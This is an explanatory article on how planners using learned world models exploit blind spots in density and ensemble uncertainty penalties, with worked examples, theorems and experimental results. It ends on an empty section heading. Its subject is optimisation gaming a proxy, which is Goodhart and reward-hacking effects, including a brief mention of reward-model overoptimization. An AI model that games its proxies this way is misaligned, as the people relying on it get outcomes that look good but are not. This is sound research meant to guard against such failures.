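# How planners exploit blind spots in density and ensemble uncertainty penalties

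## Planning with a learned model and a penalty for unfamiliar states

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns to predict the effects of its actions and uses those predictions to decide how to act. Researchers call the predictor a world model. It takes a state (such as a robot's joint angles and speeds, or a compressed camera image) and an action, and predicts the next state and often the reward, the number the agent is supposed to maximize. In *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) trace the term to an early control system by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which an extra module learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions.

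An agent with a world model can predict the results of actions without performing them, which saves time and avoids damaging robots. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has only a fixed dataset and cannot try actions in the environment at all. But a learned model tends to be accurate near its training data and unreliable elsewhere, and a search for the highest predicted reward does not distinguish good plans from plans the model is wrong about. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the predicted reward wherever the model seems unreliable. The penalty also relies on a learned estimate with its own errors, so a planner that searches hard can end up with plans that score well because their penalty is too low.

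### World models and the procedures that plan with them

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) formalises the set-up compactly. An unknown function h(s, a) determines the environment's next state from the current state s and action a, and the world model f approximates h. The models work from images, so a fixed, pretrained network first turns each image into a latent state, the vector z. Training adjusts f to minimise the squared distance between the predicted next latent state and the true one, over many triples of observation, action and next observation. To look several steps ahead, the model takes its own prediction as the next input, producing a sequence of predicted states called a rollout. Errors can compound because every step after the first starts from a predicted state, while training starts only from real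 ones.

A planner is any procedure that searches for actions, or for a policy (a rule that maps states to actions), that score well under the world model. The cross-entropy method (CEM) draws action sequences from a probability distribution, computes a rollout for each, keeps the sequences with the best scores, refits the distribution to them and draws again. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) studies a released version that draws 300 sequences in each of 30 rounds, refits to the best 30 and returns the mean of the final distribution as its plan. CEM needs only scores, so it is easy to apply to almost any model, but this version computes 9,000 rollouts for each plan.

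A gradient-based planner uses a neural network's derivatives. It starts from a random action sequence, rolls it out, measures the distance between the last predicted state and the goal, and computes how that distance would change with a small change to each action. It then shifts each action slightly to shorten the distance, and repeats. This takes far fewer rollouts than CEM, which is why Agrawal's group wanted the method to work. After they retrained their world models, it matched or beat CEM in a tenth of the time. Agents often run either planner in a loop called model predictive control, in which the agent executes the first few actions of the plan, observes the result, and plans again. This corrects some mistakes before they grow.

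Search can also happen in advance, while a policy is being trained. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) builds on an earlier algorithm that starts short rollouts from states in the dataset, stores the predicted transitions with the real ones, and updates the policy on the mixture with ordinary reinforcement learning. Each update moves the policy towards actions that score highly under the world model, so policy training is a long search against the model. CEM also searches against the model, but it produces a single plan rather than a policy.

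### The penalised objective

The method in *MOPO* replaces the predicted reward with a penalised one. For a plan or policy that passes through states s and actions a in a rollout, the score is

Σ [ r(s, a) − λ u(s, a) ],

where r is the reward, u is an estimate of how wrong the world model is at that point, and λ is a positive number that sets how much the estimate counts. (In long tasks each term also carries a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step into the future.) Yu and colleagues contrast this with MOReL, a method that Rahul Kidambi and colleagues developed at the same time, which ends a rollout as soon as uncertainty passes a threshold. A soft penalty leaves room for a few risky steps on the way to somewhere better.

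A short proof justifies the penalty. A policy's return in the world model minus its true return equals γ times an expected gap, taken over the states and actions that the policy visits in the model. The gap is the true value of the predicted next state minus the true value of the real next state. Nobody can compute it, because those values are unknown, but it is bounded. If every reward lies between 0 and r_max, the gap is at most r_max/(1 − γ) times the total variation distance between the predicted and real next-state distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability that the two assign to any one event. Yu and colleagues call u an admissible error estimator if u(s, a) is at least as large as this distance at every state and action. With such a u and λ = γ r_max/(1 − γ), the penalised return never exceeds the true return, so a policy that maximises the penalised return maximises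 a lower bound on its true return.

The proof requires a large λ, which comes to 99 when γ = 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1. It also requires u to be large enough at every state and action, including those missing from the dataset. As *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out, the real dynamics are unknown, so one can only attempt an upper bound on the distance. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that, outside the data, a provably sufficient penalty is of the order of the largest return an agent could earn. A penalty that large in effect bans the agent from leaving the data, a restriction Yu and colleagues hoped to avoid. They acknowledge that their analysis assumes an oracle that supplies an admissible u, while their implementation uses a heuristic.

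A blind spot is a region where the world model is wrong but u is low. In the proof's terms, admissibility fails there by a wide margin.

Most heuristics for u belong to one of two families. The first consists of density signals, which measure how familiar an input is. One version trains a second model to estimate the probability p(s, a) of seeing a state and action in the data, and sets u(s, a) = −log p(s, a), so rarer inputs get a larger penalty. Other versions use the distance from a predicted state to its nearest neighbour in the training data, or the error of a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove noise from familiar inputs and performs poorly on unfamiliar ones. Tian and colleagues tested nearest-neighbour distance and credit Boney and colleagues with using a denoising autoencoder to keep plans close to the data. All of these assume that the world model is accurate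 wherever data are plentiful and that the density signal correctly identifies those regions. The second assumption can fail because some density models rate quite unfamiliar inputs as familiar.

An ensemble signal measures disagreement among several world models f₁, …, f_N trained on the same task, usually with different random starting weights or different resamples of the data. Every model receives the same state and action, and a typical signal is u(s, a) = maxᵢ ‖fᵢ(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖, the distance between the average prediction and the prediction furthest from it. Designers expect the models to agree where data constrain their predictions and to be free to differ elsewhere. The signal does not measure density, so a rare input still gets a low penalty if every model extrapolates to the same prediction. This is an advantage when the shared prediction is right, but models that learned from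 the same data with the same architecture can easily make the same error.

*MOPO* doesn't quite fit this definition. Each member of its ensemble predicts a variance along with the next state, and MOPO computes u from those variances rather than from disagreement between members. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) calls this the "max aleatory" estimator, after the term for noise in the environment, and describes later variants that use the largest disagreement among members to indicate model error.

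### What the exploitability theorem covers

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), by researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Stanford University, suggests that even a good world model may not remove the need for u, although u can be wrong. The paper compares two transition models, T and T′, on a set of policies, using the same reward function. The pair is exploitable if the set contains policies π and π′ such that π earns more than π′ under T and less than π′ under T′. If T is reality and T′ is the world model, this means that the world model ranks at least two policies in the wrong order. Because only the order matters, a model that overrates every policy by the same amount is not exploitable, but a very accurate model is exploitable if it reverses two policies with similar returns.

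The main result applies to any policy set with an open subset, roughly one that contains some policy along with every slight adjustment of that policy's action probabilities. On such a set, every pair of transition models is exploitable unless both give the same ranking of policies or one gives every policy the same value. With finitely many states and actions, the value of a policy is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, so it changes smoothly. If the direction of steepest improvement at some policy differs between T and T′, a small step from there raises value under one model and lowers it under the other. The policies before and after that step are the exploiting pair. If the directions coincide throughout the open subset, the two models must rank policies identically everywhere, because a polynomial relation between rational functions that holds on an open set holds wherever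 they are defined.

A corollary shows that the result holds even within the set of near-optimal policies, however narrow the margin, and within the set of nearly deterministic ones. The reversed pairs therefore include policies that an algorithm might plausibly consider. For finite policy sets, the question of when an imperfect model is safe remains open.

None of this shows how large the reversals are. For that, the paper relaxes the definition and counts a pair as ε-exploitable only if both models prefer their favourite by more than ε. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest total variation distance between the two models at any state and action. Then no policy set contains a reversal larger than ε as long as the effective planning horizon 1/(1 − γ) stays at or below

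H(ε, δ) = [ (1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ] / 2.

With an error of δ = 0.01 and a tolerance of ε = 1 unit of reward, H is 11 steps. The paper also gives a simpler and slightly stricter rule, √(ε/δ), which yields 10. With a horizon of 100 steps and the same accuracy, the bound guarantees almost nothing, because it permits reversals of nearly 50 units when the highest possible return is 100. The bound is tight because some pairs of models attain it, although a typical pair may do much better.

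δ is the worst-case error over all states and actions, which is a problem for a learned model. A network that predicts its training distribution very well may still be entirely wrong at some state absent from the data. In that case δ is close to 1, and H falls to 1 + ε, barely more than one step. Penalties are meant to keep the planner out of those states, so that the effective δ is the error over the states it does visit.

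Neither the theorem's corollaries about world models nor the safe horizon applies to an agent that carries such a penalty, because both assume that the model and the environment share one reward. A penalised planner maximises r − λu in the world model, while the environment's reward is r. The underlying theorem is broader and covers any two value functions. If u is a fixed function of state and action, the penalised return is the value function of a problem with a different reward. On that reading, a penalty does not remove exploitability in principle, because a rich policy set still contains a reversed pair unless the penalty makes the planner's ranking agree exactly with the true one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* does not itself draw this conclusion, which is an extrapolation from the theorem's wording and would hold only for finitely many states and actions.

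This is consistent with the lower bound that Yu and colleagues prove, because ranking policies by a lower bound can put them in the wrong order even when the bound holds for every policy.

### Three plans and one wrong penalty

To illustrate the damage a blind spot can do, suppose a planner has three candidate plans, and u is the total uncertainty along each. Plan A has a predicted return of 8, a true return of 8 and u = 0.2. Plan B has a predicted return of 10, a true return of 2 and u = 0.1. Plan C has a predicted return of 12, a true return of 1 and u = 1.0. The world model predicts A's return correctly but greatly overestimates the other two. Uncertainty is high for C but low for B, so B lies in a blind spot.

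| λ | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Plan chosen | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 10 | 12 | C | 1 |
| 2 | 7.6 | 9.8 | 10 | C | 1 |
| 5 | 7 | 9.5 | 7 | B | 2 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 2 | B | 2 |
| 50 | −2 | 5 | −38 | B | 2 |

C scores 12 − λ and A scores 8 − 0.2λ, so C falls behind A once 0.8λ exceeds 4, or λ exceeds 5. On this comparison the penalty works as intended. But B scores 10 − 0.1λ, which beats A by 2 + 0.1λ, a lead that grows with λ. If a designer sees the agent perform badly and raises the penalty, the planner switches from C to B at about λ = 2.2. The true return then rises from 1 to 2, which looks like progress, but no penalty setting makes the planner choose A, whose true return is 8.

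λ can be large enough to satisfy the floor guarantee without improving the choice of plan. At λ = 80, the penalised score lies at or below the true return of all three plans: −8 for A, 2 for B and −68 for C. B still wins, with a score equal to its true return. The example needs a better u. At λ = 10, for instance, A would win if u for plan B were above 0.4.

This is an example of a Goodhart effect, which *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines as a case in which optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. The term comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to break down under pressure for control. Here u is a proxy for the world model's error. It may be a good proxy across most candidates, with high u where the error is high, as in A and C. But the planner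 chooses the plan with the top score, and plans like B are over-represented among top scores because an inflated prediction and a low penalty both raise a plan's score.

### How search turns a rare error into a likely one

B does harm only if the planner comes across it. Suppose that one in 1,000 random candidate plans lies in a blind spot. A test of the signal on a few hundred random plans might well find none of them, but the version of CEM described above draws 300 candidates in each of 30 rounds. If all 9,000 draws were independent, the expected number of hits would be nine, and the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.999⁹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.99%. After the first ten rounds, or 3,000 draws, the chance would already be about 95%.

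Draws are independent within a round, given that round's distribution, and the first round of 300 has a 26% chance of a hit. Each later distribution depends on which candidates scored well before. If a blind-spot candidate gets into the best 30, it shifts the next distribution towards itself, but with a weight of only one in thirty. If its neighbours also score well, later rounds will contain more and more of them, and the planner may settle there. If the blind spot is so small that the neighbours score badly, the candidate may disappear, and because the planner returns the mean of its distribution, one outlier does not decide the plan. The distribution may also narrow around a solution that the model scores accurately before any draw hits a blind spot, and the chance per draw can then fall far below one in 1,000. The figure of 0.9999 therefore applies to random search with a fixed distribution,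 and CEM can do better or worse depending on where the errors lie and how wide they are.

However, the refitting is biased. Tian and colleagues explain that a predicted cost is sometimes low because the plan is good and sometimes because the model underestimates the cost, and the planner keeps both kinds of plan. The longer it searches, the more underestimated plans it can accumulate.

*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) gives a bound that expresses the same trade-off. If a planner uses an inaccurate model to choose the best policy from a restricted set, its loss compared with the true optimum is at most the sum of two terms. The first is how far the truly best policy in the set falls short of the optimum, and the second is twice the largest gap, over the set, between a policy's value in the model and its true value.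 Adding policies to the set cannot increase the first term or decrease the second. In experiments on random ten-state problems, agents with little data did best when they planned with a reduced discount factor, which gives less weight to distant rewards. The best discount factor rose as more data made the model more accurate. Limiting the search can protect against errors that nobody has located, but no penalty based on a particular u can be counted on to do so.

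### Noise, extrapolation and search directed at errors

Plans like B can rank at the top for different reasons, which call for different remedies. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four kinds of Goodhart effect: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting among noisy estimates. If the proxy equals the goal plus random error, the option with the highest proxy value also tends to have a high error, so on average it is worse than its proxy value suggests. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse, which *Valuing Winners* (2026) attributes to a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler. In a penalised planner, the noise has two parts, the error in the predicted reward and λ times the error in u. A larger λ suppresses plans that u correctly flags, but it also magnifies any random error in u.

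*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how much selection exaggerates the best score. The paper covers choosing the best-measured of K proposed changes to a language-model system, but the same statistics apply to choosing among plans. Let σ be the spread of the measured scores, h² the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. When the noise is unbiased, the winner's score overstates its true value by (1 − h²)σκ on average, while its true value exceeds the average candidate's by h²σκ. If σ = 1 and half the variance is noise, then for 300 independent candidates κ is about 2.9, so the winner appears 2.9 above average but is really about 1.4 above. For 9,000 candidates κ is about 3.8, and the figures become 3.8 and 1.9. Searching thirty times as many candidates increases the exaggeration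 but also finds a better plan, so unbiased noise is a reason to distrust the predicted score but not to search less.

The conclusion depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the same simple model and finds only a very weak Goodhart effect when the error has a normal distribution. When the error has a power-law tail that is thicker than the tail of the goal, so that enormous errors are rare but not negligibly so, higher scores go with worse outcomes among the highest proxy scores. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that error and goal are independent, which there is little reason to expect to hold for a penalised planner. Blind spots resemble the thick-tailed case much more than the normal one, because most plans have small errors but a few, like plan B, have an error as large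 as the whole return of a good plan.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between extremal and regressional Goodhart to the difference between extrapolation and interpolation. A planner maximising reward may drive a robot arm at speeds that never occur in the data. The penalty exists because the world model has to extrapolate there, but u has to extrapolate too. Its designer could check it only against errors on existing data, and those checks don't determine its value at twice the recorded speed. Averaging over more models or random seeds reduces noise, but it does little to correct u if all the models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

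Causal Goodhart happens when an intervention breaks the link that made the proxy informative. It has more to do with the world model than with u. If the drivers in a dataset always slowed down before a bend, a model may learn that bends are safe. A planner that sets the speed itself removes the condition that made this true, but a density signal computed on the state alone would still classify the bend as familiar.

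Adversarial Goodhart, in the strict sense, requires a second agent with different goals who acts on the proxy. A planner does not qualify, because it only maximises the score its designer wrote down. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of policies trained against learned reward functions, reserves the term for a policy that actively manipulates the proxy, and considered the models of its day too weak for that. But a search can be directed at a signal's errors without any intent. A gradient-based planner follows the derivative of r − λu with respect to the actions, and part of that derivative points in the direction in which u falls fastest. Sometimes this direction leads back towards the data and sometimes into a blind spot, and the derivative does not distinguish between the two. Researchers use much the same procedure to construct adversarial images, which a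 classifier mislabels with high confidence. A planner can therefore reach a blind spot that random draws would hit once in a billion tries, if the slope of u leads to it.

This suggests that gradient-based planners should exploit errors more than sampling planners do, and one experiment supports this. Agrawal and colleagues compared each plan's true distance from the goal with the distance the world model predicted, on 50 unseen trajectories in PointMaze, a navigation task. With gradient-based planning, the gap between the two grew during optimisation because the predicted distance shrank and the true distance did not, whereas with CEM the gap stayed near zero. They suggest that small gradient steps easily reach latent states outside the training data, and that the objective the planner minimises has poor local minima. The first of these causes is extrapolation, so the experiment does not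 isolate the effect of directed search.

Another measurement suggests the opposite. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares the predicted return of each executed plan with the return it then received, for gradient-based and sampling planners on a navigation task with safety constraints. The predictions were too high for every planner, by 2.05 to 2.19 at a planning horizon of 10 steps and by 2.41 to 2.56 at 30. One purely gradient-based planner had the largest overestimate at the longer horizons, but only by a small margin. Much of the shared overestimate probably comes from the value estimate at the end of each plan, which the training method deliberately sets high, and an offset of that size could hide modest differences between planners. Neither experiment measured errors in an uncertainty signal. A planner that gains little from errors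 in predicted reward might still gain a good deal from errors in u, particularly at a large λ, where u dominates the slope.

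## Density models that rate unfamiliar inputs as familiar

A density penalty such as −log p(s, a) needs a model of p. For states as large as camera images, the natural candidates are deep generative models, neural networks that learn the distribution of their training data well enough to produce new examples. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that these models fail badly at recognising some quite ordinary out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. Researchers had long expected the models to recognise such inputs, because training raises the density of real data and, since total probability is fixed, should lower the density of everything else.

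### House numbers in a model of animals and vehicles

Their main experiments used Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow sends an image through reversible steps that turn the distribution of images into a Gaussian. It computes an exact density for any input from the Gaussian density of the result and a factor for how much the steps stretch the space around that input. The group trained a Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and computed likelihoods for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They measured these in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and house numbers 2.389. Another Glow, trained on pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST), averaged 2.958 on new clothing pictures and 1.833 on handwritten digits (MNIST).

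These gaps are small per dimension but large over a whole image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per dimension comes to about 3,300 bits, or 2,300 nats (the same quantity in natural logarithms). With u = −log p, an image of a house number would get a penalty about 2,300 lower than a new photograph of a horse.

PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it, and a variational autoencoder, which compresses each image into a short code, also assigned higher likelihoods to the unfamiliar images in the same pairs of datasets. Glow models trained on celebrity faces or on the much more varied ImageNet photographs likewise rated house numbers as more likely than the kind of images they were trained on. But a Glow trained on house numbers did not rate CIFAR-10 photographs as more likely than house numbers. Images of one uniform colour received the highest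 likelihoods, at 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the asymmetry with a second-order approximation. Let p* be the training distribution and q the unfamiliar one, and suppose that they have the same mean. Then

E_q[log p] − E_p*[log p] ≈ ½ Tr[ C (Σ_q − Σ_p*) ],

where C is the matrix of second derivatives of log p at the mean, and Σ_q and Σ_p* are the covariance matrices. If log p curves downwards in every direction, as a Gaussian's does, then a dataset that clusters more tightly around the mean gets a higher average likelihood. House numbers have roughly the same mean pixel values as CIFAR-10 but less variance: 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 in the three colour channels, summed over pixels, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1. For a simplified Glow whose steps stretch space equally everywhere, the predicted sign is the same whatever the network's weights. The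 approximation is crude, and in the ordinary Glow most of the advantage of house numbers came from the stretching factor, which the simplified version holds constant. But the simplified version made the same mistake.

If the sign of the likelihood gap doesn't depend on the weights, training more models should not help. The group averaged the likelihoods of five Glow models with different initial weights, and the gap barely changed. They also showed that moving an image's pixel values towards mid-grey can raise its likelihood. This matters more for planning than the result with house-number images, because it gives a continuous path along which the penalty falls while the image gets less like anything in the data.

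These results are old and come from old models, and fixes followed quickly. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues exposed density models to examples of outliers during training, and Jie Ren and colleagues compared two likelihoods instead of using one. Hyunsun Choi and Eric Jang, who had found the CIFAR-10 result independently, combined an ensemble of generative models with a different score. All three fixes change the training or the score, and none makes the plain likelihood reliable. The problem still affects how world models are designed. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) starts from the premise that a learned model of robot dynamics can assign high likelihood to physically impossible latent states.

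### The densest point can be far from every sample

Part of the problem would remain even if the density model matched the data distribution exactly. For a standard Gaussian in d = 1,000 dimensions, the log-density at the centre exceeds the log-density at a point x by ½‖x‖². Since ‖x‖² averages 1,000 for random samples, this difference averages 500 nats, with a standard deviation of about 22. Yet samples typically lie about √1,000, or 31.6, standard deviations from the centre, and hardly any are much closer.

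This is because volume falls faster than density rises as the distance shrinks. At half the usual distance the log-density is 375 nats higher, but a ball of half the radius has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less volume, which is a loss of 693 nats. The net decrease is 318 nats, and the chance that a sample lands within half the usual distance is below 1 in 10¹³⁸.

Let u = −log p. The gradient of −λu with respect to x is −λx, which always points toward the centre. If predicted rewards were equal, a planner that followed this gradient would leave the region that contains all the data and settle at the centre, where there is no data, and its penalty would fall the whole way. It would even give up as much as 500λ in predicted reward to get there.

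Whether the centre of the data is a blind spot depends on the world model, which may be able to interpolate fairly safely at a point surrounded by data. For example, the average of many recorded arm positions is often another arm position, but the average of many photographs is a blur that no camera would produce.

The size of this effect also depends on dimension. For a robot state of 20 independent Gaussian variables, the log-density at the centre is only 10 nats higher than at a typical sample. Samples lie about 4.5 standard deviations from the centre, and roughly one in 3,600 falls within half that distance. But a planner sums its penalty over a rollout. Fifty such steps, if they were independent, would form a 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, and the plan with the lowest total penalty would hold the most probable state at every step, which real behaviour practically never does. Neighbouring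 states in a real rollout are strongly correlated, so the effect should be weaker than in the independent case, but it will not vanish.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed that the Gaussian picture explains the image results. Their model of FashionMNIST gave an all-black image the highest density of any input they tried, and never generated one. They therefore replaced the question of whether an input has high density with whether it has the usual density. Let H be the entropy of the model's distribution, the average of −log p over its own samples. An input is typical if

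| −log p(x) − H | ≤ ε,

so the test rejects a suspiciously high density as well as a low one. In the Gaussian example it accepts a thin shell about 31.6 from the centre and rejects the centre itself. In practice the group estimated H from the training data, which worked markedly better than using samples from the model, and set ε by resampling held-out data. Their test caught the unfamiliar images in several of the hard cases from 2018, but its success on the same pair of datasets varied drastically with the type of generative model.

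A typicality penalty would no longer pull a planner towards the centre, but many unfamiliar inputs could still pass because the penalty puts only one condition on a thousand coordinates. A point with 31.6 in its first coordinate and zero in the other 999 has exactly the usual log-density, although the probability of a single coordinate that far out is below 10⁻²⁰⁰. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot be relied on to detect a distribution whose typical inputs all fall within the model's typical set. The test can also judge a batch of inputs by their average log-density, which makes it better at detecting a fixed alternative distribution. However, a planner that chooses every state in the batch could offset an unusually high density with an unusually low one.

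### Why a perfect density would not settle it

One might still hope that better density models will solve the problem. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that they will not, because density depends on the coordinates in which one describes an input. If z = f(x) is an invertible change of coordinates, then

p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|.

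An invertible change of variables f lowers density where it spreads points apart and raises it where it squeezes them together. The same physical situation can therefore be among the most familiar in one description and among the least familiar in another, even though both descriptions contain the same information.

Suppose that the speeds v in a robot's data follow the density e^(−v). A crawl at v = 0.01 then has a density of 0.99, about twenty times that of v = 3. If the engineer had recorded log v instead, the density would be v e^(−v), which is about 0.01 for the crawl and 0.15 for v = 3. Both densities are exactly right, but a planner that penalizes low density would penalize v = 3 more than the crawl under the first and less under the second.

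Le Lan and Dinh prove that this freedom is almost unlimited. For any continuous score that stays above some positive number, a change of coordinates that alters only one coordinate can make the density of every point equal its score. Another change of coordinates makes the density uniform, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can distinguish between points. Many methods fix the overall distribution in advance by training latent states to follow a standard Gaussian, but this does not solve the problem. In two or more dimensions, rotating a small region can swap the densities of an ordinary point and an anomalous one without changing the overall distribution.

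They also give an example in ordinary coordinates. They generate 15,625 pixels, nearly all of them shades of black, with about one in 1,000 white and one in 10,000 a particular dark grey. The white pixels look like the anomalies, but the black pixels spread over a range of colours with 1,000 times the volume of the white range, so black and white have the same density of about 0.001. A detector that uses the true distribution therefore flags only the grey.

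The argument assumes that, with unlimited data, whether an input counts as anomalous should not depend on how it is described. A sceptic could reject this principle, but it seems right for a planner's penalty. A fixed world model's error at a physical state stays the same when the state is described in different coordinates, so a signal whose ranking of states changes with the coordinates cannot track that error in all of them. A stronger objection is that nobody picks coordinates to sabotage a detector, and Le Lan and Dinh concede that this rarely happens. Their proofs show that density cannot guarantee detection, but not how often it fails in the coordinates people actually use. They also discuss concurrent work that assumes normal and anomalous inputs never overlap, and therefore attributes the CIFAR-10 result to estimation error. Le Lan and Dinh instead assume that the density is positive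 everywhere, on the grounds that even slight noise in the images makes it so.

Density's dependence on coordinates is harder to dismiss in world models, because their latent coordinates are learned in training, not chosen for measuring familiarity. For example, in *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models*, Li, Park and colleagues (2026) train an invertible encoder together with the dynamics by exact likelihood, then plan using predicted reward or distance to a goal. Someone adding a density penalty to such a model could compute it for the image or for the latent state, and the two penalties would generally rank the same futures differently.

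As a remedy, Le Lan and Dinh favour the ratio p(x)/p_B(x), where p_B is a background distribution that describes how anomalies are likely to look. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same stretching factor, which cancels in the ratio. Plain density is the special case in which p_B is uniform in the coordinates being used. A designer who uses the ratio must state a guess about the anomalies. This is difficult for a planner because the anomalies that matter are the ones its search will find, and these change with the penalty.

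### Unlucky inputs and inputs found by search

The house numbers were not chosen to fool Glow. Nalisnick and colleagues say they were interested in common datasets, not inputs built to attack a model. They distinguish their work from earlier attacks on generative models by Pedro Tabacof, Jernej Kos and their respective colleagues, which require access to the model. A gradient-based planner has that access, since it differentiates through u. Neither the house-number results nor those attacks show how often a planner would defeat a density penalty.

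When a density model misranks an arbitrary dataset, its signal must be wrong over a large region, which a search can easily find. In the image models, the error consistently favours bland, low-contrast inputs, and the greying experiment shows that likelihood rises steadily as images become greyer. Correctly flagging every benchmark dataset is much weaker evidence that a search will find no errors, because the model may still have a low penalty at some point that no benchmark contains.

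In many tasks, a planner also gains little from this error because the bland states wrongly rated as familiar earn no reward. If the task is to make a robot run, a low penalty on standing still helps little, and the same density model may correctly penalise a speed twice as high as any in the data. Image benchmarks involve no reward, so they cannot show how common blind spots with inflated rewards are. They also do not establish how denoising error or distance to the data would behave, because these signals do not use a likelihood.

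### A density score under pressure from an optimiser

In Seo and Bajcsy's work, an optimiser does push against a density score, but it searches for bad futures rather than good ones. They want robots to choose actions that still work when something unobserved goes wrong, such as more oil than usual on a spatula. A second network, the disturbance, shifts the world model's prediction of the next latent state towards the worst outcome it can find, and the robot learns actions that work despite that shift. If the disturbance could pick any latent state, it would pick impossible disasters, and the robot would not act at all.

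Two constraints hold it back. One limits how far the shifted prediction may move from the original, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The other uses a density score s from a flow-matching model, a generative network that learns to carry data to noise and back along continuous paths. Low values of s mean familiar. If J is the cost of the next latent state z′, the disturbance maximises the average of

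J(z′) − λ₁ [s(z′) − ε₁]₊ − λ₂ [KL − ε₂]₊,

where [x]₊ is x when x is positive and zero otherwise. Since s is differentiable, the disturbance can follow its slope, just as a gradient-based planner follows the slope of u. But below the threshold ε₁ the density term is zero. Unlike a −log p penalty, it offers no reward for moving from an ordinary state to an even more probable one, so it exerts no pull towards the empty centre of a Gaussian.

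The thresholds come from conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to set a cut-off that new data of the same kind will fall below with a chosen probability. For each held-out trajectory, Seo and Bajcsy take the highest score at any step. In their first experiment they had 1,000 such trajectories and allowed a 1% error rate, so ε₁ is the tenth-highest of the 1,000 maxima. This guarantees that the score will seldom reject a genuine state but, as they point out in an appendix, does not limit how many impossible states it will accept.

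That first experiment used a simulated car, observed only through images, that must avoid a circle in the middle of its arena. In one version an unseen fault randomly reverses the steering, and in the other it pushes the car sideways or along its path. The true dynamics are simple enough that Seo and Bajcsy could calculate exactly which starting states are unsafe under the worst disturbance, then count how many safe states each method wrongly judged unsafe.

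| Constraints on the disturbance | Safe states judged unsafe, reversed steering | Safe states judged unsafe, shifted position |
|---|---|---|
| KL limit and density score | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| KL limit only | 38.1% | 75.9% |
| Density score, KL limit doubled | 12.6% | 73.3% |
| Density score, Euclidean distance in place of KL | 79.0% | 0.1% |

Without the density score, the disturbance produced false predictions of disaster for a large share of safe states. The optimiser was clearly exploiting latent states that the KL limit allowed, and the density score prevented most of this.

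A variation on this experiment is closer to ordinary planning. The optimiser now chooses both the disturbance and the robot's actions to make the future look safe, and the correct answer is the set of states that are unsafe without any fault. With both constraints, the method judged 5.9% of the truly unsafe states to be safe. Without the density score, it misjudged 31.8%, because the optimiser could find a predicted path to safety from any state that was not already a failure. A planner that maximises predicted reward also favours good predicted outcomes, whether or not they are realistic.

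The benefit also appeared with a simulated robot arm that must tip one block onto another while friction and mass vary. Over 2,000 runs with one of the control policies, the arm succeeded 44% of the time with no safety filter and 73% with a filter trained against the constrained disturbance. With a filter trained without the density score, it never succeeded and still failed outright in 43% of runs, so excessive pessimism didn't make it safe. The filter in this task also used disagreement within a five-member ensemble to discourage unfamiliar actions, so the density score was not the only restraint on the search.

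In the lower half of the car table, doubling the KL limit while keeping the density score raised the error for shifted positions from 2.3% to 73.3%, almost as high as with no density score. Replacing KL with Euclidean distance had a similar effect under reversed steering. So some harmful latent states pass the density test, and the optimiser finds them once the other constraint lets it move far enough. Some of these may be familiar states that could not follow from the current one, an error that a score computed only on the next state is poorly suited to detecting. Others may be impossible states that the score wrongly accepts. Only the second explanation would be a failure of the density model itself, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two.

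Seo and Bajcsy report no direct attack on the score, such as a search for the lowest value of s among latent states known to be impossible. Training comes close to such an attack, because the disturbance network learns over 100,000 iterations in the car task and follows the gradient of s whenever s crosses the threshold. However, the network can only add a bounded correction to each prediction, and training cuts off any imagined rollout whose score exceeds ε₁. Seo and Bajcsy warn that soft penalties may still let implausible futures through, and that the guarantee for genuine states weakens as optimisation moves the model away from the data used to set the thresholds.

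## A density penalty in chemical plant control and simulated running

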